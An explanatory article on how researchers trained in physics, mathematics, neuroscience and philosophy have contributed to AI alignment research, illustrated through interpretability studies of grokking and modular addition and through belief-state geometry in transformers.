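# Physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists and philosophers in AI alignment research

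## The four backgrounds, the three kinds of work and how they are compared

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. For example, they study whether a model that behaves well in safety tests also behaves well in ordinary use. Today's AI systems are built using machine learning (ML), the branch of computer science in which engineers fit programs to data instead of writing the rules by hand. Many alignment researchers trained in ML, but many others trained in physics, pure mathematics, neuroscience or philosophy and moved to alignment later, some after a doctorate and years of research.

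It is harder than it looks to say how earlier training in physics, mathematics, neuroscience or philosophy helped alignment researchers. Seven pieces of research involving people with these backgrounds give some evidence. Comparing them requires a few definitions, some technical vocabulary and a rule for deciding which background each person belongs to.

Researchers use the word "alignment" to mean different things. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes at least three ideals in the ML literature, which it calls task reliability, social judiciousness and takeover avoidance, and argues that progress on one often undermines another. The broad definition above covers all three.

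### Interpretability, agent foundations and conceptual alignment

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network and how that produces its behaviour. For example, researchers may ask whether a model's explanation of how it reached an answer matches the computation that produced the answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a mismatch between the two as an example of the problems its interpretability team hopes to identify.

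In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) sort interpretability methods by how far inside the network a researcher looks. Behavioural methods only compare inputs with outputs. Attributional methods trace an output back to the parts of the input that most influenced it. Researchers using concept-based methods search the network's internal numbers for an idea chosen in advance, such as honesty. Mechanistic interpretability is the most ambitious, because its practitioners want to recover the algorithm itself, if possible in a form as explicit as pseudocode. Bereska and Gavves add that it draws on physics, neuroscience and systems biology, which may partly explain why people from those fields so often work on it.

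Agent foundations is the mathematical study of ideal and bounded reasoners and decision-makers, mostly without experiments on models. It asks, for example, how confident a reasoner should be in a mathematical statement that it has not yet had time to prove or refute. Much of this work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained the motive in the comments under adamShimi's 2021 essay *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*. When MIRI's researchers tried to sketch how one might align a very capable general AI, they immediately ran into puzzles about self-reference and counterfactuals, which they tried to resolve first. Bensinger did not expect a safe design to look like decision theory, but he argued that someone who is confused about whether chess is computable is in no position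 to work toward a good chess program. adamShimi doubted that there was time for this work if advanced AI came soon and consisted of neural networks. Bensinger largely agreed about the time, and gave it as the main reason MIRI had begun to diversify its research.

Conceptual alignment work defines the problem, draws distinctions and tests arguments. One example is the question of what would have to be true of a language model before it made sense to say that it believes something. This work is close to philosophy but not identical to it. Joe Carlsmith, who has an Oxford doctorate in philosophy and left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, treats philosophy as the narrower domain in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*.

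Researchers draw the border between agent foundations and conceptual alignment differently. adamShimi uses "conceptual" for all the work of clearing up confusions and looking for approaches, and contrasts it with "applied" research, which tests those ideas by experiment and adapts existing fields to alignment. A theorem about ideal reasoners is conceptual under that definition. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Carlsmith reserves the word for research that people cannot readily evaluate by experiment or by formal methods. Einstein's relativity does not qualify, since physicists could check it both ways. A proved theorem about reasoners would not qualify either, although the claim that the theorem matters for real AI systems might well. Treating agent foundations as its own kind of work avoids having to choose between these definitions. It also separates proofs, which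 a referee can verify line by line, from proposals such as an account of what belief is, which can be assessed only by further argument.

A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* had found two very different figures for how long small neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed after release, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating both experiments would only have confirmed both numbers. He attributed the difference to a wrong assumption about what one of the experiments was measuring, and argued that ordinary science relies on this kind of conceptual insight all the time. Carlsmith agreed that it does but kept his definition, because an experiment could settle the matter once somebody had the idea. Both points seem right. A neuroscientist's main contribution to an interpretability paper may therefore be a suspicion about a measurement, which the paper's category would not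 show.

The categories sort research, not people, as adamShimi stressed; he put one post by the researcher Steven Byrnes under each of his two headings. The three kinds of work do not cover the whole field. When Anthropic advertised its 2026 fellowships, it also listed methods for supervising models that surpass their supervisors, defences against hostile inputs, and "model organisms", which are models researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them.

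### What a transformer computes

A neural network is a function containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. The simplest layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a second list b, and applies a simple nonlinear function f, such as replacing every negative number with zero:

h = f(Wx + b)

Stacking many layers gives a function that can fit very complicated data.

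The training loss measures how badly the network does on its training data. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that prediction is −log p. With p = 0.5 the loss is about 0.7, and with p = 0.01 it is about 4.6. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. Engineers choose the loss, the data and the layout of the network, but nobody writes the procedure the trained network uses to get its answers. The loss does not reveal that procedure, because it depends only on the outputs.

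The transformer is the layout behind most current language models. Each token of the input becomes a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Every layer then does two things to the vector at each position. An attention component brings in information from other positions (in most language models, only earlier ones), and a feed-forward component processes each position on its own. Neither component overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what was there:

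x → x + attention(x), then x → x + feedforward(x)

This running vector is the residual stream. Later layers can use whatever earlier layers have added to it, and after the last layer one more matrix turns it into a probability for every possible next token. (Real transformers also rescale the vector along the way, which matters for some calculations but not for the general idea.)

Activations are all the numbers the network computes while it processes an input, including the residual stream. They change with every input, whereas weights stay fixed once training ends. A single activation usually means little by itself. Anthropic's introductory leaflet *Unlocking AI understanding* compares activations to letters of the alphabet, which, apart from exceptions like "I", carry meaning only in combination. Researchers therefore tend to look for patterns across many activations.

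A linear probe is the simplest tool for finding one. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish sentences about the past from sentences about the present. She runs a few thousand labeled sentences through the model and records the activation vector h for each. Then she fits a list of numbers w and a constant c so that the weighted sum w·h + c is positive for past sentences and negative for present ones. Finally, she tests the probe on sentences she didn't use to fit it.

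If a linear probe works, the information is in the activations in a form that a weighted sum can read, but the model may not use it. Checking whether it does requires an intervention, which means changing the activations and observing the output. Anthropic amplified a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model then brought up the bridge in reply to almost any query.

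### Assigning a background

In this comparison, a researcher's background is the field of their longest research training before their first alignment work. Researchers are ML-trained if that field is machine learning, and from outside ML if it is physics, mathematics, neuroscience or philosophy. The most recent degree can badly misrepresent someone who spent six years on physics and one on a conversion course, although it would be easier to look up.

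The rule is hard to apply in several cases. Some people have two fields. Josh Batson leads work at Anthropic on circuits, the small mechanisms inside models. The host who introduced his Stanford talk, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, said that his academic training is in pure mathematics and that he then worked on genomics and computational microscopy at the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub. The rule counts him as a mathematician and ignores his biology, which may have been the more useful half of his background. Trenton Bricken, also at Anthropic, has a Harvard doctorate in systems biology, which isn't one of the four fields. According to *Trenton Bricken*, a profile in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, he designed his own undergraduate major in biological and artificial intelligence. Neuroscience is the closest label, but his training included ML from the start.

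Others have little formal training to classify. Chris Olah, who led the interpretability teams at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, has no undergraduate degree (*Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*). He learned research inside ML laboratories, so he counts as ML-trained, though his route was unusual. Neel Nanda has more formal training. Introducing him on the podcast AXRP (2023), Daniel Filan described a path from Cambridge through a series of research internships to Anthropic. Nanda's degree was in mathematics, so mathematics is his background, but he studied it as an undergraduate and did not spend years proving new theorems.

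Some mathematicians came to alignment through theoretical computer science, the study of what computers can and cannot do efficiently. Paul Christiano, for instance, took a mathematics degree at MIT and a doctorate in theoretical computer science at Berkeley. Such people are better grouped with the mathematicians, because they were trained to write proofs rather than fit networks to data, though a university would class them as computer scientists along with ML researchers, and that part of their background should be kept in mind.

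### Anthropic's hiring notice of 2023

Most members of Anthropic's interpretability group, a leading team, had earlier careers outside ML, according to an often-cited thread that Olah posted in July 2023 to recruit for the group. He named physics, mathematics, biology, neuroscience, data visualization and software engineering. In the accompanying formal advert, *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, Anthropic asked for a strong record of scientific research "in any field", some work on interpretability and familiarity with Python.

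The statement is weaker evidence than it sounds. Olah was talking about careers, not research training, and a former software engineer may be much closer to ML than to physics. He gave no count, and he was trying to persuade outsiders to apply, which gave him a reason to stress how many had already made the move. The group was also small. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) put it at 17 people in April 2024, after ten hires during 2023, and estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time posts in mechanistic interpretability worldwide. "Most members", nine months earlier, probably meant around ten people.

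No newer figure seems to exist. In late November 2026, the team's web page described its research but not its members' training. In a research scientist advert online in January 2026, Anthropic still asked for a record in any field, so people from other fields could apply, but how many were hired is unknown. Recruitment may also have shifted towards engineers. Traders Union's *Christopher Olah seeks research engineers for interpretability team at Anthropic*, a short item on a finance site, reports that Olah was looking for about ten experienced ML infrastructure engineers, with no interpretability experience required. Anthropic's openness also has limits. In its fellowship advert, it invited people "regardless of previous experience" but asked for a strong technical background in computer science, mathematics, physics, cybersecurity or a related field, which a philosopher could reasonably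 read as excluding them.

### Four questions for each case

The same questions go to all seven pieces of research:

1. What did the earlier training supply? It might be a theorem, a laboratory technique, a distinction from the philosophical literature, or only a habit of mind. A theorem is easy to trace to its home field. A habit is not, and researchers' own accounts of where their ideas came from deserve some caution.
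2. What did the researchers have to learn or borrow from ML? In advice to applicants, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the company's interpretability team reported that academics often lack exposure to large codebases and to fast, team-driven research. People from engineering more often needed time on ML fundamentals and on the particular difficulties of basic science.
3. Did ML-trained researchers reach the same result? If they did, the outside training was not necessary, though it may have made the work quicker or the explanation better. If they did not, perhaps none of them tried. The comparison is a live one in interpretability, because ML researchers who study language were examining the insides of networks before the mechanistic school had its name.
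4. How well has the result held up? For an experiment this means replication, and whether the finding survives in larger models. A correct proof stays correct, so there the doubt is about whether its assumptions fit any system that people build.

Almost every case involves a team, which makes the first two questions harder to answer. When a physicist, a neuroscientist and an ML engineer co-author a paper, a reader can rarely tell who had which idea, and it may have been the engineer's work that made the experiment possible.

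The seven cases were chosen because the people involved left a good written record that allows some comparison between backgrounds. They are not a random sample, and the selection leans towards successes because unsuccessful research seldom leaves such a record.

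## Modular addition: one small network studied by mathematicians, physicists and ML researchers

The first case concerns very small networks trained on modular addition. The task is to add two whole numbers, divide by a fixed number p (the modulus) and keep the remainder. Hours on a clock work this way with p = 12. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 14 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 2.

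Modular addition doesn't require a neural network, but researchers train networks on it because they know the right answer for every possible input, can train a network quickly on one graphics card, and can then inspect every weight. People from mathematics, physics and ML have all studied these networks since 2022, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the three fields.

### Grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers at OpenAI on tables of operations such as division modulo 97. They gave each number to the network as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about its size or digits. They used part of the table for training and the rest for testing.

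Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the division table. It answered its training questions almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance for about 100,000 steps, then climbed to near-perfect by about a million. They called this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking". The jump came later when they supplied less data, and for some operations the network never generalised. Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other adjustments.

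Alignment researchers care about grokking because ordinary test scores don't show that it is about to happen. If a large model could acquire an ability this abruptly, a safety test run shortly beforehand would not detect it.

Power and colleagues also plotted the trained weights for modular addition and saw the numbers arranged in a circle. They did not work out how the network used the circle.

### The clock algorithm

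On a 12-hour dial each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is 60 degrees past a full turn, so the answer is 2. No separate division by 12 is needed, because angles wrap around every 360 degrees.

A network can store an angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a trained transformer did this, and then added the angles in three steps:

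1. It turns each input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency, or how many times the numbers go round the circle between 0 and p.
2. It combines the two inputs with the school identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is largest when c is the right remainder.

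One frequency would be enough in principle, but it separates right from wrong answers poorly. The network in the main experiment used p = 113 and the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is almost a full turn of 113. That wrong answer falls elsewhere on the circles for the other frequencies, so if all five had equal weight, it would score about 1.4 in total, against 5 for the right answer.

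Nanda and colleagues trained the network, which had one layer and 512 neurons, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. They then applied a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies, to its weights and outputs. Five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the outputs. Removing any one of them seriously harmed the network's performance. Removing everything else from the outputs reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest seems to have been noise.

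Nanda and colleagues then used the algorithm to study how the network had changed during training. They defined two progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour. Barak and colleagues had introduced the idea in 2022. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output, and it measures how good the general solution has become. Excluded loss is the training loss with those five frequencies removed, and it measures how much the network still depends on memorised answers.

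The measures divided training into three phases. The network memorised its examples during the first 1,400 passes through the data. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually built the clock mechanism, while test performance barely changed. Test accuracy jumped only in the last phase, which lasted until about pass 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

Nanda's mathematics degree helped, but any physicist or electrical engineer also learns Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities as an undergraduate. Fewer people knew where to look inside a transformer, which Nanda had learned at Anthropic. He wrote that without the mentorship of its interpretability team "this investigation would never have happened". Tom Lieberum first noticed the periodic patterns, Nanda worked out the algorithm, and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley suggested framing the result around progress measures.

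### An effective theory and a solution on paper

In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) studied when a network generalises rather than which algorithm it uses. All six authors listed MIT's physics department as their address. This is weaker evidence of physics training than a degree, but their methods also come from theoretical physics. They used an effective theory, which replaces a complicated system with a much simpler one that still reproduces the behaviour of interest.

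Their simplified network stores a vector E for each number, adds the two vectors and passes the sum to a decoder, which produces the answer. Suppose the training data include 6 + 8 = 14 but not 5 + 9. If the vectors satisfy E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈, the decoder receives the same input for both sums and must output 14 for 5 + 9 too. Four vectors that satisfy such an equation form the corners of a parallelogram, so how well the network generalises depends on how many parallelograms its vectors form.

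Liu and colleagues replaced the real training process with one in which the vectors move so as to reduce

ℓ = (average of |Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|² over the parallelograms the training data imply) / Σ|Eₖ|²

They compared the vectors to particles that exert forces on one another. With enough training examples, the only arrangement that brings ℓ to zero is an evenly spaced line, which makes every unseen sum come out right. For ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicted that this would take about 40% of all sums, and real networks changed behaviour at about the same point. The theory also predicted that more data would speed up learning, but it matched the measured times only roughly.

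The group also drew a phase diagram, like the charts that show at which temperatures and pressures water is ice, liquid or vapour. Its axes were training settings such as the decoder's learning rate and weight decay, and its phases were comprehension (the network generalises promptly), grokking, memorisation and confusion (the network fails to fit even its training data). Grokking lay between comprehension and memorisation, and Liu and colleagues interpreted it as a symptom of badly chosen settings. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 53, they removed the delay in generalising with strong dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

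Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) followed this up in *Omnigrok*, which traced grokking to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. They used this finding to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic.

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down a set of weights that solves the problem. He listed both Meta AI and the University of Maryland's physics department, where he belonged to a centre for condensed matter theory. His network has two layers and no attention, and each hidden neuron squares its input. Squaring a sum of two waves produces a product of them:

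(cos x + cos y)² = cos²x + cos²y + 2 cos x cos y, and 2 cos x cos y = cos(x + y) + cos(x − y)

The network needs only the term in x + y. Gromov gave each neuron's two input waves random phases (starting points) and set the phase of its output wave to their sum. Across many neurons, the x + y terms then line up, while the others keep random phases and largely cancel. This is interference, which physicists learn early. Accuracy approaches 100% as the network gets wider. When Gromov trained such networks in the ordinary way, their weights ended up close to those in his formula.

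He also borrowed the inverse participation ratio, a measure of how concentrated a wave is, from the physics of localisation. The ratio rose from the start of training, and rose faster when grokking began. Nanda's co-author Lawrence Chan had tracked the same kind of concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality.

Nanda and Lieberum had already described the algorithm in an August 2022 blog post, which Gromov cited, so he did not find the waves independently. But he could explain why the weights worked without analyzing a trained network. Others then built on his formula. Morwani and colleagues proved that in a wide enough network of this type, any solution that separates right from wrong answers by the largest possible margin must have this form. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates their theorem. *Grokking Modular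 Polynomials* (2024) extended the formula to multiplication, for which Gromov had no solution.

The groups disagreed about whether grokking requires weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, meaning pressure towards simpler solutions. Gromov's networks grokked under plain gradient descent with no regularisation, and Power and colleagues had also used no weight decay for their most dramatic example. The account in which weight decay removes the memorised answers is therefore probably right for Nanda's network, but it cannot explain every case of grokking. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) notes that Gromov's result also counted against the idea that grokking is peculiar to transformers.

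### The pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that a small change to the network could produce a different procedure. The MIT team included Ziming Liu and Max Tegmark from the physics group, and Jacob Andreas. They used p = 59 and replaced the transformer's attention with a constant, which left the network without an easy way to multiply its inputs.

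The resulting algorithm takes the midpoint of the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoints of 9 and 5, 8 and 6, and 11 and 3 all lie on the line that joins 1 and 7 through the centre. Each of these pairs adds up to 2 on the dial, and every other answer has its own line. The network only has to determine which line the midpoint is nearest to, or which slice of the pizza it is in.

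The weakness is in pairs that sit opposite each other. 10 and 4 also add up to 2, but their midpoint is the centre of the dial, where all the lines cross. In the formula for the score, this appears as an extra factor:

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor makes the pizza network less certain when its inputs are far apart on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula, which includes this factor, explained about 99% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 75% for the clock formula. One circle gave 33% accuracy and three gave 91%, so the network evidently uses other circles to handle the inputs that one circle handles poorly.

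They then varied the strength of attention continuously from zero to normal. The trained networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, at a point that depended on their width. The physicists called this a phase transition, a term also important in singular learning theory.

The physics group's simplified model of 2022 already added the two vectors before decoding them, and one figure showed a decoder divided into pizza slices. Liu and colleagues had chosen that model because it was easy to analyse, and the simplification may have led them to the second algorithm.

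Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that solved the task, and around a tenth of the deeper ones, arranged their numbers in clean circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. The clock correctly describes some networks, but a researcher who had examined only one of them could easily have taken it for the general answer.

### The dispute over group multiplication

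Modular addition is the simplest example of a mathematical group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Another group, S₅, consists of the 120 ways of reordering five objects, where combining two means doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks on seven groups in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) to test whether different networks learn the same thing. Chughtai did the work in MATS, a fellowship for new alignment researchers.

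They used representation theory, which studies groups by representing each element g as a matrix ρ(g), so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the clock algorithm is a special case of the general method. In the general method, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(abc⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab. The core idea came from Sam Marks.

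The evidence looked strong. In a network trained on S₅, two such traces explained 85% of the variation in the outputs. Deleting the part of the neurons' activity that corresponded to the main product matrix raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

Stander, Yu and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI, rebuilt the same set-up and reached a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). They found that almost every neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values, which matched cosets. A coset is one of the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. For example, the 24 orderings that put object 5 in first place form a coset. In their account, each neuron receives one number from a and one from b, and the two cancel if and only if the product falls in that neuron's coset. Enough tests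 of this kind, such as whether object 5 is in first place, identify the product without matrix multiplication.

They argued that most of the earlier paper's evidence fitted both accounts. They proved that a network's outputs will correlate with the traces even if it only counts the cosets two elements share. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers.

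They also tested a prediction unique to their account. If cancelling to zero is what matters, the sign of a neuron's input should be irrelevant, so replacing the usual nonlinear function with the absolute value should do no harm. With this change, the average loss over 128 networks dropped from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to less than 10⁻¹². Nanda, a co-author of the paper they were criticizing, had told them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

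Both teams knew the relevant mathematics well, and Stander's had found the same matrix patterns in its own data before it noticed the cosets. The intervention persuaded them, and mathematical knowledge alone would not have settled the question. Power and colleagues had already published a plot in 2022 in which the weights for S₅ formed clusters, and their caption identified the clusters as cosets.

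Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, largely reconciled the two accounts by showing that each described part of the same structure. They found that the matrices were present after all, but acted by shuffling a small fixed set of vectors, such as the corners of a tetrahedron. Because each vector can land in only a few places, a neuron takes only a few values, one for each coset.

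Wu and colleagues also proposed a stricter test: researchers who understand a network should be able to prove how accurate it is faster than by trying every input. With the new explanation, they could prove at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the S₅ networks in a third of the time. For the other 55%, the explanation was not precise enough to prove accuracy that high. Neither earlier explanation gave a useful guarantee on its own.

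### What later work settled

By 2024 modular addition seemed to have several unrelated solutions: the clock, the pizza and Gromov's, which uses every available frequency, whereas Nanda's network used five. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) unified them in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. The two lead authors work in computer science at McGill University and at the AI institute Mila, so by affiliation this was an ML result, although the mathematics is group theory.

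McCracken and colleagues started from the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder defines a coset, the set of numbers that leave that remainder, and the answer is the number that both cosets share. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, so they defined approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. They argued that clock, pizza and attention-free networks all narrow down the answer by overlapping such sets.

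Their theory also explains why some networks use more frequencies than others. A number of frequencies that grows only with the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. One-layer networks with fixed inputs learn all the frequencies, as Gromov described. Networks that have more layers or can learn their own input vectors use far fewer. Experiments on networks of up to four layers, with both prime and composite moduli, confirmed this.

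A pizza network loses confidence on distant pairs, unlike a clock network, so the difference that Zhong and colleagues measured is still real. Whether the two count as one algorithm depends on how much detail a description should include. The labels had also become less secure by 2025, when *On the geometry and topology of representations* described the two kinds of transformer only as "claimed to learn" clocks and pizzas.

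The cause of grokking is clearer too. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Varma and colleagues explained it in 2023 as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one that weight decay favours. They predicted two new effects from this and then observed both. In one, a network that has grokked goes back to memorising if it is trained further on too little data.

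Work on the theory continues, much of it now in mainstream ML. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) takes training a network like Gromov's as its main motivation. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) cites a paper on grokking from that year's ICLR, a leading ML conference.

### Different questions, and the step to large models

The groups mostly asked different questions. Nanda's team asked what one trained network computes, Liu's team asked when a network generalises, and Gromov asked whether the weights could be derived on paper. Their answers are compatible, apart from the disagreement over weight decay. Only the group multiplication papers gave conflicting answers to the same question, and the researchers' backgrounds do not explain that disagreement.

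Background seems to have influenced which questions researchers asked more than their ability to answer them. A physicist would naturally draw a phase diagram, while an ML engineer might have changed the settings until the delay went away. But ML researchers discovered grokking, published the first pictures of the circle and the cosets, and later produced the unifying theory. They would probably have found the clock algorithm too, though perhaps not as soon.

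The methods carried over to large models less well than the warnings did. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures applied to one task. They also could not predict when the jump would come. To use progress measures, researchers usually have to understand the finished mechanism before going back through saved copies of the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still names grokking as the setting where this has worked most completely. None of these studies tested whether a language model adds numbers on circles.

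Stander and colleagues concluded more generally that a proposed mechanism is only a theory until someone has tried to disprove it. They had every possible input, a network small enough to examine neuron by neuron and a century of mathematics about the task, but still found it hard to be sure of the mechanism.

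## Belief-state geometry: a physicist and a neuroscientist predict what a transformer represents

The physicist Paul Riechers and the neuroscientist Adam Shai, who later founded the research organisation Simplex, used a theory to calculate a shape that a transformer's activations ought to contain, then trained the transformer and looked for it. The researchers who found the clock algorithm had instead worked backwards from a trained network to its method.

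### Beliefs about a hidden state

Their theory was computational mechanics, the physics of predicting random processes. It grew out of chaos theory, in which even exact laws of motion allow prediction only for a limited time. Physicists led by James Crutchfield at the University of California, Davis, wanted to know how well anyone could predict such a system, and how much of its past they would have to remember. (The name marks a contrast with statistical mechanics. Engineers use it for an unrelated subject, the computer simulation of mechanical systems.)

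The theory relies heavily on hidden Markov models, which are machines with internal states. At each step, the machine emits a token and moves to a state, possibly the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the tokens but never the states. With enough states, perhaps infinitely many, such a machine can generate any random sequence, including text.

The observer's belief is a list η of probabilities, one for each state. For every token x there is a matrix T(x), whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a machine in state i emits x and moves to state j. When x arrives, the observer updates:

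new belief = ηT(x) / ηT(x)1

The formula is Bayes' rule. The **1** at the end is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, which equals the probability the observer gave to x beforehand.

The Zero-One-Random process is simple enough to work by hand. It emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its states are S0 (about to emit 0), S1 (about to emit 1) and SR (about to emit the random bit). An observer who arrives partway through gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is a 1:

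- S0 never emits a 1, so it contributes nothing.
- S1 always emits a 1 and moves to SR, which gives SR 1/3.
- SR emits a 1 half the time and moves to S0, which gives S0 1/6.

The total is 1/2, and dividing by it gives a belief of 1/3 in S0 and 2/3 in SR. If the next token is also a 1, the machine can't have been in S0, so it must have been in SR and moved to S0. The observer is now certain of S0 and will know the machine's state from then on.

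Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026), in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, count seven beliefs that this observer can hold: the starting one, those after seeing 0, 1 and 10, and the three certainties. Each belief consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it defines a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. The seven points are the belief-state geometry of the process. With more states, the triangle becomes a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent. The general name for these shapes is a simplex.

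The observer thinks 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next at the start, after 10, and after 01, but holds a different belief in each situation. After 01, for example, the observer knows that a random bit is coming and that a 0 will follow it, which it couldn't know at the start. A predictor that treated the three situations alike would predict the next token just as well but later tokens less well. In 2001, Shalizi and Crutchfield proved more generally that a network that carries a running memory and predicts each next token as well as possible must keep everything about the past that bears on the entire future. Transformers have no running memory of that kind, so the theorem only suggested a hypothesis about them.

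### The predicted fractal

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested the hypothesis on a process called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. With their settings, the process stays in its current state 90% of the time, and 85% of the time it emits the token that matches the state it arrives in. Tokens are therefore strong but inconclusive evidence of the state, and an ideal observer is 85% sure of the matching state after one A and about 97% sure after two.

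Because the beliefs never become certain, they don't settle on a few points. Each token has its own update, which squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself. Applying the three updates repeatedly, in every possible order, produces a fractal with infinitely many points, although the machine that generates the tokens has only three states.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token of Mess3. The training data did not include the hidden states. They then calculated the ideal belief for every possible input and fitted a linear probe to map the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the three probabilities in that belief. When they plotted the mapped activations, the fractal appeared.

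A map with 64 input variables might produce a pattern by accident, so they ran several controls. They fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, and the error was similar. They also shuffled which belief belonged to which input, keeping the same fractal as the target. The map fitted to the shuffled data sent every input to the centre of the triangle. In copies of the network saved during training, the fractal emerged gradually.

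In Mess3, however, beliefs and next-token probabilities determine each other exactly, so a linear probe cannot show which of the two a network represents, as Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. A second process in the 2024 paper gives better evidence. It emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ. It has five states and 36 possible beliefs, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of these beliefs. Distances between the true beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in these measurements (an R² of 0.95), while distances between next-token predictions accounted for only 31%.

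This second geometry appeared only when they combined the activations of all the layers. Shai said later that they had not been looking for this, but that the theory explained it. The last layer only has to produce the next token, so the network can drop any other distinction before that layer.

The theory implied that the network contains the information in some form, but did not explain why a linear map should work. At a hackathon, Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved the second process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The finding that ordinary training leads to a linear form comes from experiments.

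### What each founder brought

Riechers and Shai described the origins of this work to Daniel Filan in a 2024 episode of AXRP, *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*. Riechers brought the theory to the collaboration. Crutchfield had taught him as an undergraduate, and he earned his doctorate in theoretical physics in Crutchfield's group. He also has a master's degree in electrical and computer engineering, according to MATS's profile *Paul Riechers, Adam Shai*. He had never thought much of neural networks, which the group had dismissed around 2016 as unprincipled.

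Shai had spent about a decade in neuroscience, most recently training rats and studying how expectations affect the visual cortex. He told Filan that the usual method was to find the simplest task that involves the ability being studied, train an animal on it and then look inside its brain. The Mess3 experiment has much the same design, with a transformer in place of the rat. Shai had come across computational mechanics years earlier and talked about it to his lab mates, but had never found a way to apply it to brains.

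At first, neither of them thought the theory applied to transformers. Computational mechanics deals with systems that change over time, whereas a transformer passes its input straight through its layers without a loop. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, later a co-author, pressed them both. He contacted Riechers unexpectedly to say that computational mechanics was the answer to AI safety, and Riechers thought he sounded "like a crazy person". But they kept talking, and Riechers realized that position in the text could serve as time. Shai then taught him the details of the transformer, and Sarah Marzen, another specialist in the theory, joined them.

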